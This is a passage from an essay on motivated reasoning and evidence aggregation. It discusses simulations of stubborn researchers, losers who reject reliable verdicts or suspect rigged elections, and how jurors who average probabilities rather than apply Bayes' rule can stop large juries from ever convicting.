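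The bias against unwelcome results may not be the main cause of the improvement in these simulations. Each test has 1,001 possible results, so even the most likely one is improbable. Someone who already knows that B works half of the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of about 2.5 per cent, so at t = 0.25 she accepts that result only 40 per cent of the time. She accepts a disappointing 470 successes 25 per cent of the time. She therefore ignores most of what she hears, including results that fit her beliefs perfectly, and some of the improvement may come from reduced communication, as in Zollman's simulations. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many mechanisms help groups in this way, including habit, errors in communication and sparse social networks. A funding agency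 could also help by paying for work on the unpopular treatment, which would not require anyone to misread data.

Strong confirmation bias does harm. In their original study, Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a rule under which people always reject results whose probability falls below a threshold. Some members then kept preferring A whatever the others reported, and groups split permanently. If people might accept any result, the group eventually agrees, because those who reject one report will receive thousands more. In Cremin's line, by contrast, each person chooses only once, so rejected evidence may be lost to everyone further back.

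The simulations also differ from the earlier models in where evidence comes from. A voter or a restaurant customer has one private signal, which exists regardless of what she does. In a queue, a customer who favours her own signal delays the cascade and so reveals evidence that would otherwise stay hidden, but she does not create any. Sincere voters already reveal all their signals, so stubbornness cannot reveal more. In the bandit model, a researcher who refuses to give up B produces 1,000 new observations of it in every round. Gabriel and O'Connor's result therefore supports some tolerance of stubbornness in science and other open inquiry, where people can keep running tests, but it has little bearing on a jury that will hear no more evidence.

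Their researchers are also attached to what they currently believe, whether or not they want it to be true. If they all wanted A to be the better treatment, for example because their employer sold it, the same stubbornness would keep them testing A and make them slower to discover that B was better.

### Verdicts that the losers reject

Even a group that usually decides correctly may not end a dispute. The case for relying on a procedure assumes that it is more reliable than the people who disagree and that they know this. Under those assumptions, a Bayesian would change her mind when the verdict went against her.

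A motivated person may not accept a reliable jury's verdict. Suppose that a jury which is right 98 per cent of the time acquits a defendant whom she wants to be guilty. If the weight w on what she wants to believe is 0.3, the weighted average gives her a belief in innocence of 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69 per cent, so she reluctantly accepts the verdict. If w is 0.5 or more, no jury could convince her. If she instead rejects unwelcome evidence whose strength exceeds a threshold, as in Cremin's model, making the jury more reliable could lead her to dismiss its verdict.

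She can also decide that the procedure was unfair. Little, Mack and Pepinsky (2026), in *Biased learning from elections*, model this with two parties that compete repeatedly and are unsure whether elections are fair. Each party would like to believe that the electorate shares its preferences, so it chooses a more extreme platform than it otherwise would, which makes the other party more extreme as well. A party that does badly can conclude that the election was unfair rather than that its platform was unpopular. Over repeated elections, the parties disagree more and more about whether the system is fair, even if their platforms move closer together.

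A simpler example with the weighted average shows how a defeat divides opinion about fairness. Suppose a party's platform is equally likely to be popular or unpopular, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the election is rigged against the party. The party wins a fair election exactly when its platform is popular, and it always loses a rigged one.

| After the party loses | Chance that its platform was popular | Chance that the election was rigged |
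|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 9% | 18% |
| Supporter who wants the platform to be popular, w = 0.3 | 36% | 43% |
| Opponent who wants it to be unpopular, w = 0.3 | 6% | 16% |

The supporter suspects fraud without any separate wish to believe in it, like the reader in Little's example who decides that a newspaper is biased. The Bayesian also becomes more suspicious after the defeat, so some loss of trust among losers is reasonable and does not by itself show motivated reasoning.

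Evidence from the United States suggests that such beliefs can change. Using nationally representative data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections, Reifler and coauthors found that even supporters of Donald Trump changed their views about election fraud when randomly assigned to see fact-checks. People saw little about fraud online, and most of what they did see already questioned the claims. The researchers conclude that inattention is a key reason the belief in widespread fraud persists. The response to fact-checks counts against a rule under which people always reject strong unwelcome evidence. It is compatible with a moderate w, since someone can move towards the truth but less far than a Bayesian would.

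### An error that large juries do not correct

Large juries can tolerate jurors who want their own signals to be right, but some other departures from Bayes' rule do more harm. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) begins with a question about a genetic trait that 1 per cent of newborns have. The trait is present in 70 per cent of babies who test positive on test A and 20 per cent of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent, given whether a baby has the trait. How likely is a baby who tests positive on both to have it?

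The answer is 98.3 per cent. The initial odds are 1 to 99. Test A alone raises them to 7 to 3, a factor of 231, and test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, a factor of about 25. Together, the tests raise the odds to almost 58 to 1. When Piccione and Rubinstein put a version of this question to 93 people, saying only that the trait was very rare, 3 per cent gave an answer high enough to be right. One in five gave 45 per cent, the average of the two figures. The researchers did not pay participants for accuracy, but they report that many colleagues familiar with probability were also surprised by the answer.

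Averaging can stop a jury from convicting anyone. Suppose that two jurors must both vote guilty to convict, the defendant has a 10 per cent chance of being guilty, and each juror's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The jurors want to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 8/9. A Bayesian juror with a guilty signal supposes that the other juror is voting guilty too. Two guilty signals together make guilt 90 per cent likely, so she votes to convict. A jury of Bayesians convicts 81 per cent of guilty defendants and 1 per cent of innocent ones. A juror who averages considers each guilty signal separately. Each implies a 50 per cent probability of guilt, so the average is also 50 per cent. She therefore votes to acquit, and the jury never convicts.

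Adding jurors does not help. Piccione and Rubinstein consider larger juries that must be unanimous to convict and whose members receive signals of varying strength. As a Bayesian jury grows, the fact that everybody else is voting guilty becomes such strong evidence that jurors vote to convict on weaker and weaker signals of their own, and the chance of a wrong verdict approaches zero. An averaging juror gives the others' votes only half of the weight. If she requires a probability of guilt of at least z, then even when those votes make guilt certain, her own signal must imply a probability of at least

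2z − 1.

At z = 0.9 this is 0.8. In a large jury, at least one juror's signal will almost certainly fall short, so nearly every guilty defendant goes free. The same happens even if a fixed proportion of the jurors are Bayesian, because each averaging juror has a veto.

Jurors who adopt the higher of the two probabilities make the opposite mistake. A large jury of them convicts every guilty defendant, but also convicts so many innocent ones that, by the jurors' own standards, the result is no better than never convicting.

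Averaging also prevents opinions from becoming more accurate as they spread. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's models, each newcomer to a society averages her private signal with the opinion of one randomly chosen person. Nobody's opinion ever becomes extreme enough to outweigh a newcomer's own signal. If signals are wrong a third of the time, a third of the population therefore always leans the wrong way, the same share as if nobody had consulted anyone.

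Piccione and Rubinstein offer these models as illustrations, not realistic descriptions of juries. They accept that few voters reason about being pivotal, and that people may not combine a signal with an inference from others' votes the way they combine two medical tests.

The damage also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and jurors convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. The average of two probabilities is then above one half exactly when the probability given by Bayes' rule is, so the averaging jurors would vote just like Bayesians, including in the earlier majority jury with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6. But if that jury required a 90 per cent probability of guilt, averaging jurors would never vote to convict. An impression of guilt implies a probability of two thirds, so even if a tie among the others proved guilt, the average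 would be only 83 per cent. Jurors who wanted their own impressions to be right, with w = 0.3, would still reach the correct verdict in a large enough jury, because they apply Bayes' rule to the tie.
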